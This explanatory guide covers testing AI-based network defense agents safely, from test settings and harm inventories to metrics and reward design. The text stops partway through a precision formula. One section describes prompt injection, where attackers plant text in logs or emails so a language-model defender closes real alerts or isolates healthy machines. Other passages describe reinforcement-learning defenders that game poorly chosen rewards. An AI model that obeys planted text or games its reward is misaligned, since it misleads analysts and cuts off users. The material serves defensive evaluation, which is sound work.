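# How to test AI security defenders against real attacks without endangering the systems they protect

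## What a learned security agent does and why it is hard to test

A learned security agent is a program that detects or responds to attacks on a computer network using a rule that comes from data, trial and error, or a language model. Older security tools follow handwritten instructions, such as to block a particular address or raise an alarm at a particular file. A learned agent generalizes from examples to new activity. A growing number of these agents also act on their own detections by disconnecting a machine from the network or suspending an account. Researchers often call the agent the defender and its opponent the attacker.

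Large organizations usually have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their systems, sorts alerts and responds to intrusions. Much of the team's information comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs on each computer, records activity, raises alerts and can block a program or isolate the whole machine. Many alerts concern harmless activity, and a defender that treats such activity as an attack has made a false positive error.

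Speed is the main argument for handing some of this work to software. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that intruders now use language-model frameworks to automate stages of an attack, and that the agency has responded to numerous such incidents in government bodies and critical infrastructure. The attacks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but they move faster and hit more targets. CISA advises organizations to name people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. An agent that takes such actions on its own needs at least as much testing, but the most informative place to test it is the network where its mistakes would do the most damage.

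### The kinds of learned defender

A detector scores activity as more or less likely to be hostile. On its own it changes nothing on the network. When it makes an error, analysts investigate a false positive or are not alerted to an attack. But vendors increasingly connect detectors to automatic responses. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, part of its Defender products, uses several kinds of learned model, including neural networks and small language models. It correlates signals from computers, accounts and email into a single incident, and can then isolate a device, block an internet address or disable a user's account. Security staff can undo each action.

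An alert-sorting agent works one step later, on alerts that other tools have raised. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges whether an alert reflects a real attack. If it judges the alert a false positive, it closes it; otherwise it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Its permissions let it read security data and manage alerts, so it cannot take a server down. It can still do damage by wrongly closing an alert, which may be the only one an intrusion produces.

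Response agents choose among actions to take on the network, and researchers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step *t*, the agent makes an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward *r*ₜ. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Vendors also use "policy" for the options in their products, which are more clearly called "settings". Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

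*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to use two commands. One powers a machine off, and the other blocks traffic between that machine and the rest of the network. The agent picks the command and the target. Its task is to keep an attacker off the machines while limiting the disruption it causes. Without a penalty for disruption, it could simply switch everything off. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning in security, likewise notes that a badly chosen reward can produce a worthless policy that scores well by locking every account.

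Language-model agents with tools are the newest kind. The model reads alerts and logs as text, reasons about them, and calls programs that search records or change the network. *COHORT (2026)*, a paper on testing network defenses by replaying attacks, contrasts these agents with ones trained by reinforcement learning, which are opaque and hard to move from one network to another. A language model already has general knowledge and can explain the actions it proposes. The harm an agent can do depends on its tools. It can only read records if all it has is a search function, but an administrator's command line lets it change anything the administrator could.

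These kinds are at different stages of development. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), which focuses on reinforcement learning, Oesch, Austria and colleagues wrote that autonomous defense agents were "still not used in practice". Two years later, Nyberg and colleagues wrote that their own approach still needed significant work before it would be of practical use. Microsoft, however, already sells detectors that disable accounts. Testing is therefore already a problem for working products, although most published experiments are on research agents.

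### One intrusion, from foothold to theft

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion through a small company network built from eight virtual machines. Two web servers face the internet. A database server and a time server, which keeps the other machines' clocks in step, sit behind them. Another part of the network contains an internal web server and three workstations. Every five seconds the defender receives a short report on each machine: how many new alerts it raised, whether it is running, whether a decoy is active on it, whether a trap has fired, and when any exploit attempts or contacts with a decoy occurred.

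The intruder scans from outside and exploits a known flaw in a backup plug-in for WordPress, the software behind the public websites. This gives it a command line on the first web server. The defender receives only one more alert for that server, which looks like the alerts for every other malformed web request that morning. From the web server, the intruder lists the services on the private machines and guesses a weak password on the time server. There it finds a script that any user can edit and that the machine runs on a schedule with full administrator rights. The intruder rewrites the script, waits for the next scheduled run and gains those rights. It then finds the database password in a file on the time server, logs in to the database and copies the tables.

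The defender's reports never show that a machine has been compromised or that the intruder has gained administrator rights. They show rising alert counts, which normal staff activity also raises. While the attack runs, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that is indistinguishable from reconnaissance. A backup job opens a session on the time server that overlaps with the intruder's session in the log. The internal web server sends legitimate queries to the database during the theft. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The attacker, the users and the defender all change the network's true state, and the defender works from incomplete observations of it.

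The defender can isolate a machine, reboot it, increase its logging, set a decoy or wait. Isolating the first web server after that single alert would have stopped the attack but also cut off everyone using the site. A reboot clears whatever the intruder keeps in memory but also ends users' sessions. Increasing the logging doesn't disrupt users, but it doesn't stop the attack either.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system with no real value, set up so that attackers reveal themselves by touching it. Du and Kiekintveld wrote two attackers. Avoidant leaves a machine at the first suspicious sign, while Enticed tolerates suspicious signs when the prize looks good. A fake login service on the time server would catch Enticed, but Avoidant would recognize it and leave the machine. The alerts would then stop, and someone reading the log afterwards could not easily tell whether the intruder had given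 up or moved to a quieter machine, or whether an administrator had been triggering the alerts all along.

### Why a live trial is hard to read

On the eight-machine network, every episode lasts about eight minutes and includes an attack. A real network may go months without a serious intrusion while its users set off alerts every day. The base rate is the share of events or alerts that belong to real attacks. When it is tiny, even a low error rate on harmless activity can produce far more false alerts than true ones. A trial can also end without a single serious attack, so a quarter without incidents doesn't show whether the defender is excellent or useless.

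Nobody labels a real attack as it happens. Du and Kiekintveld logged every action and target of their scripted attackers and used the log to train their agent to predict the attacker's next move. A live network has no such log. Analysts reconstruct some intrusions later, but only those that left traces somebody followed up. This limits what even good production figures can show. Microsoft reports a confidence level of 99% or higher for its automatic containment actions, based on production data. By Microsoft's own definition, that figure measures precision, the share of detector hits that were real attacks. It excludes attacks that no detector flagged, and the verdict on each hit depends partly on the outputs of machine-learning models. Researchers often assume they will have better information. Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 19 relied at least partly on conditions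 that a real deployment could not meet, such as a steady supply of accurate labels in real time.

Researchers also cannot rerun a real intrusion. Oesch and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning takes thousands to millions of rounds, each of which starts from a known state, runs to the end, and resets. With eight virtual machines, a reset takes 35 to 90 seconds. A working company cannot return its whole operation to an earlier state, and even if it could, the intruder would not come back to repeat the attack.

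Without a second run, an evaluator can't know what would have happened if the defender had acted differently. Suppose the defender isolates the web server at the first alert and nothing further happens. The isolation may have stopped a theft, or the alert may have been a malformed request and the isolation interrupted business for a morning for no benefit. If the agent only recommends isolation and the staff decline, the log records what the intruder did on an open network, but the evaluator can only guess how the same intruder would have reacted to a closed one. In a laboratory, the evaluator can run both branches from the same snapshot and compare them.

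Attackers also change their methods. An adaptive attacker, human or machine, changes strategy after seeing how the defender behaves, whereas a fixed attacker follows the same script regardless. A defender can fail even when one fixed attacker is replaced by another. In a simulated network of 13 machines, McFadden and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server. The defender scored −19.0 on average against that attacker, where zero is the best possible score, but −104.1 against another scripted attacker that tries to take over the whole network on its way to the server. Training against both attackers changed the scores to −40.2 and −79.2, so the defender did better against the second attacker but worse against the first. The experiment did not include an adaptive attacker, but one that studied the defender and looked for the behavior it handles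 worst should do more damage than either script.

The defender may also change during a trial. Microsoft maintains its disruption models through continuous engineering "rather than a single static release point". Its triage agent can store analysts' corrections as lessons and apply them to later alerts, though Microsoft currently offers this feature only for email and collaboration alerts. The tools that feed an agent also change as they receive new detection rules and software updates, and the network changes as devices join and leave. A six-month trial may therefore average the results of several versions of the defender, none quite the same as the one in service at the end. Freezing the agent for the trial would solve this measurement problem, but the frozen version would gradually fall behind the attacks. *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence* (Vyas, Bolton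 and colleagues, 2025) lists continuous learning under evolving threats among the open problems in moving agents from research to real networks.

### More realism, more harm

Most of these difficulties shrink in a laboratory, where the evaluator decides when attacks happen, knows the truth about each one and can start again. But laboratories are less realistic, and agents often do worse when they move from a simulator or test network to a more realistic setting, a loss that researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Du and Kiekintveld describe the choice as a ladder, with cheap but unrealistic abstract simulators at the bottom and production networks at the top, where everything is real and each experimental action has some adverse effect on operations.

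When their own agent was still unsure which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating a machine and rebooting it, which disrupted users for no gain. The users were scripts, so nobody lost any work, but the same behavior in a hospital would interrupt staff. It would be worse still in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as power, water or factory equipment. Security tools that involve no learning have already caused real outages. Real users, real attackers and actions with consequences make a live trial convincing, but they also let an error hurt somebody.

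Evaluators use six main settings, which differ in what is real and in what an error can reach.

| Setting | How it works | What is real | What can come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The defender runs on recorded traffic, logs or alerts whose course is already fixed | The recorded events; the defender's choices cannot alter them | No running system; the recordings may expose private data |
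| Simulator | Actions change variables in an abstract model, and no real software runs | The agent's policy; the network, users and attacker are all models | Nothing directly; a misleading score can do harm later, if it leads to deployment |
| Cyber range | Real software runs on an isolated network of real or virtual machines | The software, the exploits and the effects of each action; users, and often attackers, are scripts | The range itself, and outside systems if an attack escapes |
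| Decoy | Systems with no real value wait for intruders | The attackers and their tools; there are no honest users to disturb | Neighboring systems and third parties, if an intruder uses the decoy as a base |
| Watch-only trial (shadow mode) | The agent runs on live data, and its decisions go into a log without taking effect | The network, the users and any attackers; the agent's actions have no consequences | Private data that the agent reads, and security if staff relax their own watch |
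| Limited authority (staged authority) | The agent acts on the live network, starting with few, reversible actions and gaining more in steps | Everything, including the consequences within the agent's permissions | Live services and users' access, up to the limit of those permissions |

The settings are only roughly ordered from least to most realistic. A decoy can attract real attackers, but it has no users whose habits resemble an attack, so it tests little of what made the example intrusion hard to see. A watch-only trial has users and their noise, but the agent's response never affects attackers. Only limited authority combines users, attackers and consequences, and even there an evaluator who wants an attack on a particular day has to stage one.

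## List the ways a trial could damage the protected systems

Before a live trial, the evaluator needs a written list of what could go wrong. It is safer to base this list on everything the agent could do or cause if it behaved badly than on its intended behavior. That requires an inventory of every command the agent's account can run, whether or not the designers expect the agent to use it, and of the software the trial installs, with its privileges. The inventory should also cover the records the agent reads, who can write to them, and any existing protection that the trial switches off or delays. For each machine, it should note who or what depends on it. On the eight-machine network described earlier, the time server's importance is easy to miss without a list of the machines whose clocks it sets.

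Harm can arrive by five routes:

- The agent blocks or shuts down something the organization needs.
- A faulty update to privileged security software reaches every machine at once.
- An attacker provokes the agent into harming its own network.
- Hostile text in a log or an email misleads an agent built on a language model.
- Staff let a real attack run so that they can measure the agent.

Test attackers that leave their test environment are a further danger, which depends on how the evaluator contains them.

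### Blocking something the organization needs

On January 13, 2023, an automatic rule in Microsoft Defender began deleting Windows shortcuts, the icons people click to start programs. The rule was meant to stop macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explained that an update had introduced faulty detection logic and the rule deleted files that matched it. A corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft wrote a repair script that recreated them for many of the affected programs, and ten days after the error the script had reached version 5.0.

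Only organizations that ran the rule in block mode lost files, because in audit mode the rule only records what it would have blocked.

A similar error in 2026 affected root certificates, the files a computer uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that an April 30 Defender update labeled legitimate DigiCert certificates as malware and removed them from some machines. Microsoft had quickly added the detection in response to a real incident involving compromised DigiCert certificates, but had made it too broad. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told customers that the next update should restore the certificates automatically. But some organizations had already mistaken the alerts for a real infection and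 rebuilt whole systems. Even an agent that can only raise alerts can therefore cause expensive damage when people act on false ones.

Some side effects are hard to foresee, so the list also needs a general entry for unexplained faults on trial machines, with someone assigned to investigate them. For example, York University (2025) reported that a wave of false Defender detections in November 2025 may have stopped webcams from working, a fault few evaluators would have listed.

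These cases involved vendor detections that went out in updates and don't show how often a learned defender would make the same mistake. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attacker called NodeZero, and they ran it against an eight-machine laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender. Between attacks, language-model agents chose which Defender rules to turn on. The agents favored a rule against stealing passwords from memory. It fired 55 times, mostly on routine Windows activity, while NodeZero made 370 attempts at that kind of theft. Defender reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the rule may have caught more than the log shows. Still, an agent that turned this rule on in a working company would have blocked ordinary system processes.

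### A faulty update that reaches every machine at once

Endpoint security software often runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and stop almost anything. An error there can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 began with an error of this kind. The company's EDR program, the Falcon sensor, frequently receives files of detection rules between full software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule introduced that February. Its definition called for 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the early rules and the company's automated tests all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value, and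 several live deployments went smoothly.

One of the two rules released on July 19 required a specific value in that field. The program that checked rules before release was written on the assumption that 21 inputs would arrive, so it passed the rule. The sensors then tried to read a 21st value beyond the end of the list, and the computers crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reported that millions of Windows devices were affected. CrowdStrike needed until July 29 to get about 99% of its Windows sensors back online.

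The company changed the code and the way it releases rules. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests try a specific value in every field. The company also tests each new rule, where previously it relied on a test of the first rule of each type. It then releases new rules to a small group of machines, a practice called canary testing, and expands the release in stages. It waits at each stage to collect data and can withdraw a rule that causes trouble. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these updates.

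CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as separate from the sensor's AI models, so the outage is not a case of a learned agent making a bad decision. It is still relevant because a trial often installs privileged software on many machines and updates it frequently. Even an agent that only watches can crash a computer if it has a kernel component. The smooth deployments before July 19 gave no evidence about how the sensor would handle a field it had never read, and a trial agent's good record is likewise little evidence of how it will handle new kinds of input.

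Staged release delays protection for the machines that are updated last. Microsoft was hurrying to protect customers when it released the DigiCert detection. During a trial, though, the organization still has its existing defenses, so there is seldom a good reason to send a new version of the experimental agent to every machine on the same day.

### An attacker who provokes the defender

The simplest form of this attack is much older than learned agents. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock them all out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. An agent that isolates machines or blocks addresses gives an attacker more ways to cause disruption, because the attacker only has to make a valuable machine or address look hostile for the agent to cut it off.

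Prinos and Brush saw part of this mechanism by accident. In their early trials, alerts from finished attacks accumulated and raised the risk scores of the laboratory machines. Defender's automatic response then became more aggressive. It contained user accounts, isolated machines and cut later attacks short. Defender was right to stop those attacks, but the trials show that accumulated alerts can trigger severe responses, and an attacker can produce alerts easily.

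Two details of the experiment make deliberate provocation look more worrying. Containment fell almost entirely on the account NodeZero had taken over first, so an attacker may have some choice over who gets locked out. The researchers could release isolated machines automatically but had to release contained users by hand, so several hundred locked accounts on a Monday morning would be an outage.

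The amount of provocation needed is also hard to predict. Defender's containment events rose from 111 to 991 between two attacks on the same laboratory, two days apart, with the same settings.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a defender with several safeguards against damaging the network it protects. It starts an investigation when one machine makes more than 25 login attempts in ten seconds, which an intruder could do at will. Before it isolates a machine or takes any other containment action, the system is supposed to rehearse the action on a model of the network and look for other failures it would cause. One example is quarantining the only working DNS server, which translates website and other names into network addresses. Without it, much of the network would appear to be down. The design also requires a script to reverse each proposed action. Vallabhaneni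 and colleagues measured the system's accuracy and speed, but not whether the rehearsals predict failures or the scripts work.

A cruder precaution is to give the agent a list of machines it may never touch and a limit on its actions per hour. An intruder who learns of these restrictions can hide on the exempt machines, or use a burst of decoy activity to exhaust the hourly limit before the real attack. This risk is usually acceptable in a trial because the analysts and existing tools can still act where the agent cannot.

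### Hostile text in what the agent reads

A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has written into the data. This attack is called prompt injection. Security agents are unusually exposed to it because attackers write much of the text these agents read. A web server's log contains the text of each request, the record of a failed login may include whatever the visitor typed as a username, and a suspicious email consists entirely of the sender's words. In the example intrusion, the intruder could put text in the web server's log before breaking into anything.

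An agent deceived by text that an attacker planted in its data might close a real alert as harmless. With broader permissions, it might isolate a healthy machine or unblock a compromised one. For each data source, the inventory should record whether an outsider can write to it and what the agent can do after reading it.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, lists prompt injection among the risks that AI adds to a system. It warns that manipulating AI systems can bypass security and safety measures, and it recommends inspecting a model's text inputs and outputs. It describes no incident involving a security agent, so it supports including the danger on the list but doesn't help estimate how likely it is.

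SENTINEL-RL reduces the exposure by using a separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to choose the next step instead of its language model. The policy works from a numerical summary of login records, so it cannot follow instructions hidden in a log. However, the language model writes the explanation that a human analyst reads before approving an action, and a second language model checks the evidence. Hostile text could mislead either model, and through them the analyst. Vallabhaneni and colleagues designed these checks for a model that sometimes makes things up, which is a milder problem than an attacker writing text to mislead it.

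An evaluator doesn't need a live attacker to test whether text planted in the logs can change the agent's decisions. They can add harmless test phrases to a copy of the logs and compare the agent's decisions with and without them. If the decisions don't change, the agent could still be vulnerable to phrases that weren't tested.

### Letting a real attack run

When a defense stops an attack early, testers learn little about what the agent would have done next. Prinos and Brush ran into this problem when Defender's accumulated alerts left them with several nearly empty test runs, so they began clearing the alerts, releasing isolated machines and resetting risk scores between attacks. They also switched off Defender's cloud-based protection because Microsoft could have changed it during the experiment. These steps were sensible in a laboratory, but on a working network they could release a real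 intruder from containment.

A milder version is routine. Prinos and Brush cite Microsoft's advice to run each new Defender rule in audit mode for 30 days, watching for false positives, before letting it block anything. If an attack arrives during that month, the rule records it and lets it through. The practice is easy to justify because the organization is no worse off than before it had the rule.

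A trial can also endanger systems by weakening protection that already exists. An evaluator may want to remove an old rule to get a clean comparison, or withhold an alert from the analysts to see whether the agent finds the intrusion unaided. Microsoft's customers faced a similar tradeoff in 2023, when a faulty security rule deleted shortcuts. The company's early guidance was to move the rule into audit mode, which stopped the deletions but also stopped the rule from blocking malicious macros.

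A trial is safest when the agent adds to the existing defenses and analysts respond to a suspected intrusion exactly as they would without a trial. The evaluator then gets no data on the rest of the attack. That loss is worth accepting in writing before the trial, because it will be tempting to delay the response once a real intruder appears. The example intrusion took only about eight minutes, so even a short delay could mean losing the whole database.

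### Why operational technology is worse

All five routes also exist in operational technology. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects incidents that began with ordinary maintenance or security work.

Network traffic alone can make some of the devices malfunction. A ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which ones respond, barely affects office computers. On a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, a sweep made one arm swing through 180 degrees, although its controller had been on standby. In a chip factory, a sweep for a routine inventory froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006, two water pumps failed after their controllers stopped responding, and operators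 had to shut down a reactor. Later tests showed that the controllers crashed under heavy network traffic. An agent that only gathers information can therefore do harm if it does so by sending queries to the devices, and it is safer for the agent to read a copy of the traffic instead.

An error can also do physical damage that no software can undo. NASA staff applied a security patch to a component that controlled a large engineering oven. The resulting reboot stopped the oven from running properly and started a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also disabled the alarm, so the fire burned undetected for three and a half hours. Errors can interrupt physical services too. A gas utility hired consultants to run a penetration test, which is an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses. They were supposed to test the office network, but they strayed into a part connected to the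 control system and locked up that system. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Restarting is also slow. In 2008 a software update on one Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant reset data on the control system. The safety systems interpreted the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. Stouffer and colleagues warn that some equipment may not restart at all after a power cut if it keeps its program in memory that needs power. Even correct containment can disrupt operations. When ransomware struck Colonial Pipeline's office systems in 2021, the company stopped more than 5,500 miles of pipeline as a precaution, with no evidence that the attack had directly affected the control equipment.

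These are selected anecdotes, several nearly two decades old, and they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Newer controllers may be sturdier, but CISA notes that many industrial sites still rely on older equipment. An evaluator also seldom knows in advance which device will react badly.

Stouffer and colleagues conclude that "live operational systems should never be used for testing" changes. They add that protective software installed without enough testing can block necessary control actions. CISA does permit testing in production, but only after tests on dedicated equipment and then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached. It advises operators to keep a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, and to maintain a way to switch to conventional automation or manual control. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to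 make safety decisions".

CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the industrial network and give the AI system no lasting access back into it. During a trial, a learned defender can work this way by reading a copy of the plant's data from the business network and sending its advice to a human operator.

### Rating each action by what it takes to undo it

Evaluators can compare the harms on the list more easily if they rate every action the agent can take. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use three tiers. Their agent gathers information freely and carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, after an automatic check. A human must approve any action the researchers consider irreversible, including disconnecting a machine. Microsoft, by contrast, lets Defender isolate devices automatically. The disagreement is partly about what "reversible" means. Staff can reconnect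 a machine with one command, but they cannot recover the orders it missed while offline.

The ratings below therefore separate the command from its consequences. They assume a small company network with one industrial controller attached. The times are rough estimates, counted from when somebody notices the error. An evaluator should replace these estimates with times from rehearsals, then use the ratings to decide which actions the agent may take first if the trial later gives it authority in stages.

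| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | Changes nothing on most systems; nobody can recall private data that has left the network | The people in the records; in OT, also the device if the agent questions it directly | None for the reading itself |
| Raise an alert | Staff can close the alert, but not recover the time they spent on it | The security team, and any system they change because of it | Minutes; days if they have rebuilt machines |
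| Block an address | Fully reversible command; lost visits and messages may not return | Everyone who shares the address, perhaps a supplier's whole office | Minutes |
| Isolate a host | Reversible command; interrupted work may be lost | The machine's users and every service that depends on it | Minutes to reconnect; hours for dependent services to recover |
| Shut down a server | Partly reversible; whatever was only in memory is gone | All its users, or the whole network if it handles names or logins | Minutes to hours; longer if it fails to restart |
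| Change a controller | Staff can restore the setting, but often not the physical effect | The equipment, its product and people nearby | Hours to days; damaged equipment may need replacing |

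## Decide what counts as success and how many trials it takes

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the measures, the baselines, the number of trials and the result that would count as a pass. Any trial produces many numbers, and afterwards it is easy to find one that favors the agent.

Reasonable measures can also rank the same agents differently. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated company network on which researchers compare learned defenders. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited its scoring using KEEP, one of its two reference defenders. A hand-written rule for restoring machines was right 65.2% of the time by KEEP's own criterion, against 45.6% for KEEP. Yet the rule scored 333 points lower than KEEP, almost entirely because the simulator deducted a point for every restore command, including commands it then ignored.

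### Recall, precision and time to containment

Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent catches. Precision, which Microsoft reports for its containment actions, is the share of alarms that are real. An agent can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or near-perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant attacks, so neither number means much alone.

A defender's recall depends on whether the evaluator counts alerts or intrusions. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In the last 20 months, three successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts, of which 1,101 came from a single break-in to a database server. An agent that caught only that break-in would have a recall of 98.8% if the evaluator counted alerts, but 33% if the evaluator counted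 intrusions, which is the figure that matters to the organization.

The evaluator also has to define a false positive. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that security staff attribute most of their false positives to "benign triggers", where the tool correctly recognized legitimate activity, such as a scan by the organization's own testers. At the Illinois center, at least 49% of alerts were benign triggers and another 27% came from attacks that failed. Whether an alarm about a failed attack is correct depends on what the agent does next. An analyst may want to know about the attempt, but isolating a healthy server in response is a mistake.

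Time to containment is the time from the intruder's first success to the moment the intruder can do no more harm. In the database break-in, the intruder connected at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password, and the first alert came at 3:44. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11, so containment took almost three and a half hours. Measuring from the first alert would shorten that figure by only two minutes, but it would make containment look quick even when an intrusion had gone unnoticed for a month.

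An average containment time can mislead. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of attack and repair, recommends reading the mean alongside the whole distribution of durations. Suppose an agent contains nine intrusions in two minutes each and the tenth in ten hours. The mean is about 62 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times. An intrusion that the agent never contains has no containment time, so leaving it out makes the average look better. It is safer to report the share of intrusions that the agent contains within a fixed limit and to count the rest as failures. For the example intrusion on the eight-machine network, the limit would have to be well under eight minutes.

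### Adding damage to disruption

A defender that stops every attack by disconnecting the company has perfect recall and fast containment. To catch this, the evaluator needs a joint cost that adds the attacker's damage to the defender's disruption:

*J* = *w* × *A* + *D*

Here *A* is the total damage the attacker does during the trial, *D* is the total disruption the defender causes, and *w* is the weight on damage. If both totals are in money, *w* is 1. Otherwise, someone accountable for the business should choose *w* before the trial, and the evaluator should report whether the ranking of agents changes under other plausible weights.

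Damage might include the value of each compromised machine for as long as the intruder controls it. Disruption includes lost work and staff time spent on false alarms. *ADAPTD* (2026), a paper on automated defense against long-running intrusions, defines a cost that combines the risk that the attacker takes another part of the network, the expense of changing the firewall, the business lost when the defender blocks traffic, and the expense of reinstalling systems that were never compromised.

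Doing nothing must always be one of the baselines. It causes no disruption, only weighted damage of *w* × *A*₀, where *A*₀ is the damage from an unopposed attacker. The agent is worth having only if *w* × (*A*₀ − *A*) is greater than *D*, meaning that the weighted damage it prevents exceeds the disruption it causes. Agents can fail this test. On a Swedish cyber range, Nyberg and colleagues found that doing nothing sometimes beat every automated defender. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) shows mathematically that even a defensive action that almost always works can be worse than waiting and repairing the system afterwards.

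The baseline also keeps a defender from getting credit for attacks that would have failed anyway. The Illinois intruder tried several other machines without success before finding the open database. A defender that had isolated those machines would appear to have stopped several attacks.

Laboratory trials tend to make the do-nothing baseline look worse than it is, because every episode contains an attack. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the company faces five serious intrusions a year. The agent has to prevent an average of $73,000 of damage per intrusion to break even. If the laboratory simulates only the minutes around each attack, the score omits most of that daily cost. The evaluator can correct this by measuring disruption on days without attacks, then scaling both the cost of mistakes and the damage prevented to a year.

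On a live network, the do-nothing baseline is the existing tools and analysts without the agent. Comparing the agent with no defenses at all would overstate its benefit. A simple handwritten rule is another useful baseline, because an agent that cannot beat it is hard to justify.

### Why the training reward is not enough

Researchers usually score a reinforcement-learning agent by the reward it trained on. This shows how well the agent learned to earn the reward, but not whether the reward describes good defense. The reward may also contain terms that its users don't know about. For example, the reward tables in CAGE 4's documentation omit a one-point penalty for restoring a machine. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty accounts for 41% of the points KEEP loses and about 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert.

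Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents on five different rewards and compared the agents on a measure that doesn't depend on the reward. They used two simulators. They configured Yawning Titan as a line of 2 to 50 machines, with an attacker that attempts a takeover on 90% of steps and never fails. MiniCAGE has 13 machines in three zones, and its attacker heads for an important operational server. For each reward and each version of the network, they trained 25 agents separately and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

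Their ground-truth score for a step is the number of machines the attacker controls either partway through the step or at its end, whichever is larger. A lower score is better. Ordinary scores count only the machines the attacker controls at the end. If the attacker takes a third machine and the defender restores it before the step ends, the ordinary score is two and the ground-truth score is three.

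The difference can be large. One reward gave the agent a point for every step that ended with no machine compromised. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained with this reward earned a perfect 100 points per episode, even though the attacker held an average of 0.9 machines at some point in each step.

These agents nevertheless did well by the ground-truth measure. Across all the Yawning Titan networks, with decoys available, agents with this simple reward averaged 2.7 compromised machines, and agents that also lost a point when the attacker held every machine averaged 2.0. Agents with more detailed rewards, which subtracted a point for each compromised machine and in one version also penalized actions, averaged 6.2 to 6.3. Agents whose reward only penalized the loss of the entire network did worst, averaging 10.3. Bates and colleagues suggest that such a reward gives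 an agent less and less to learn from as it improves.

In MiniCAGE, the choice of score changed the ranking. Agents trained with the simple reward had the fewest compromised machines in the ground truth, 1.29 against 1.41 for agents trained with the simulator's standard reward. When the researchers scored the same agents with the standard reward, the simple-reward agents did worse, at −1.37 points per step against −0.99.

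The ground-truth score should not by itself decide which agent is better either. The gap in MiniCAGE is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The score also weights all machines equally. Agents with the simple reward mostly kept the attacker on ordinary users' machines, but the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 with the standard reward. A company that depends on that server might reasonably prefer the standard agent.

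The score also omits disruption. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, the agents with the simple reward restored a machine on every step. That was the best strategy in a simulator that didn't penalize restorations, but it would be intolerable in an office. In MiniCAGE, the same reward led to fewer restorations than the standard one, 66 per episode against 86, so the problem depends on the simulator. To measure damage and disruption together, an evaluator can use the ground-truth score for damage but needs to record every defensive action for disruption.

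The timing of moves is another assumption to settle in advance. When Bates and colleagues varied the order, so that the attacker sometimes acted twice in a row, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 6.9 for agents with the simple reward and from 5.7 to 13.2 for those with the most detailed reward. Real attackers don't take turns, so a result that holds only for one fixed order is weak evidence of how a defender would perform against them.

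### What a tiny base rate does to precision

Suppose an organization receives 50,000 alerts a day and 0.01% of them, or five, belong to real attacks. An agent catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It produces an average of 4.75 true alarms and about 2,500 false ones a day, so its precision is about 0.2%. At two minutes per alarm, analysts would need more than 80 hours a day to check them all. If the agent isolated a machine at each alarm, it could halt work at most companies within hours.

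The general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

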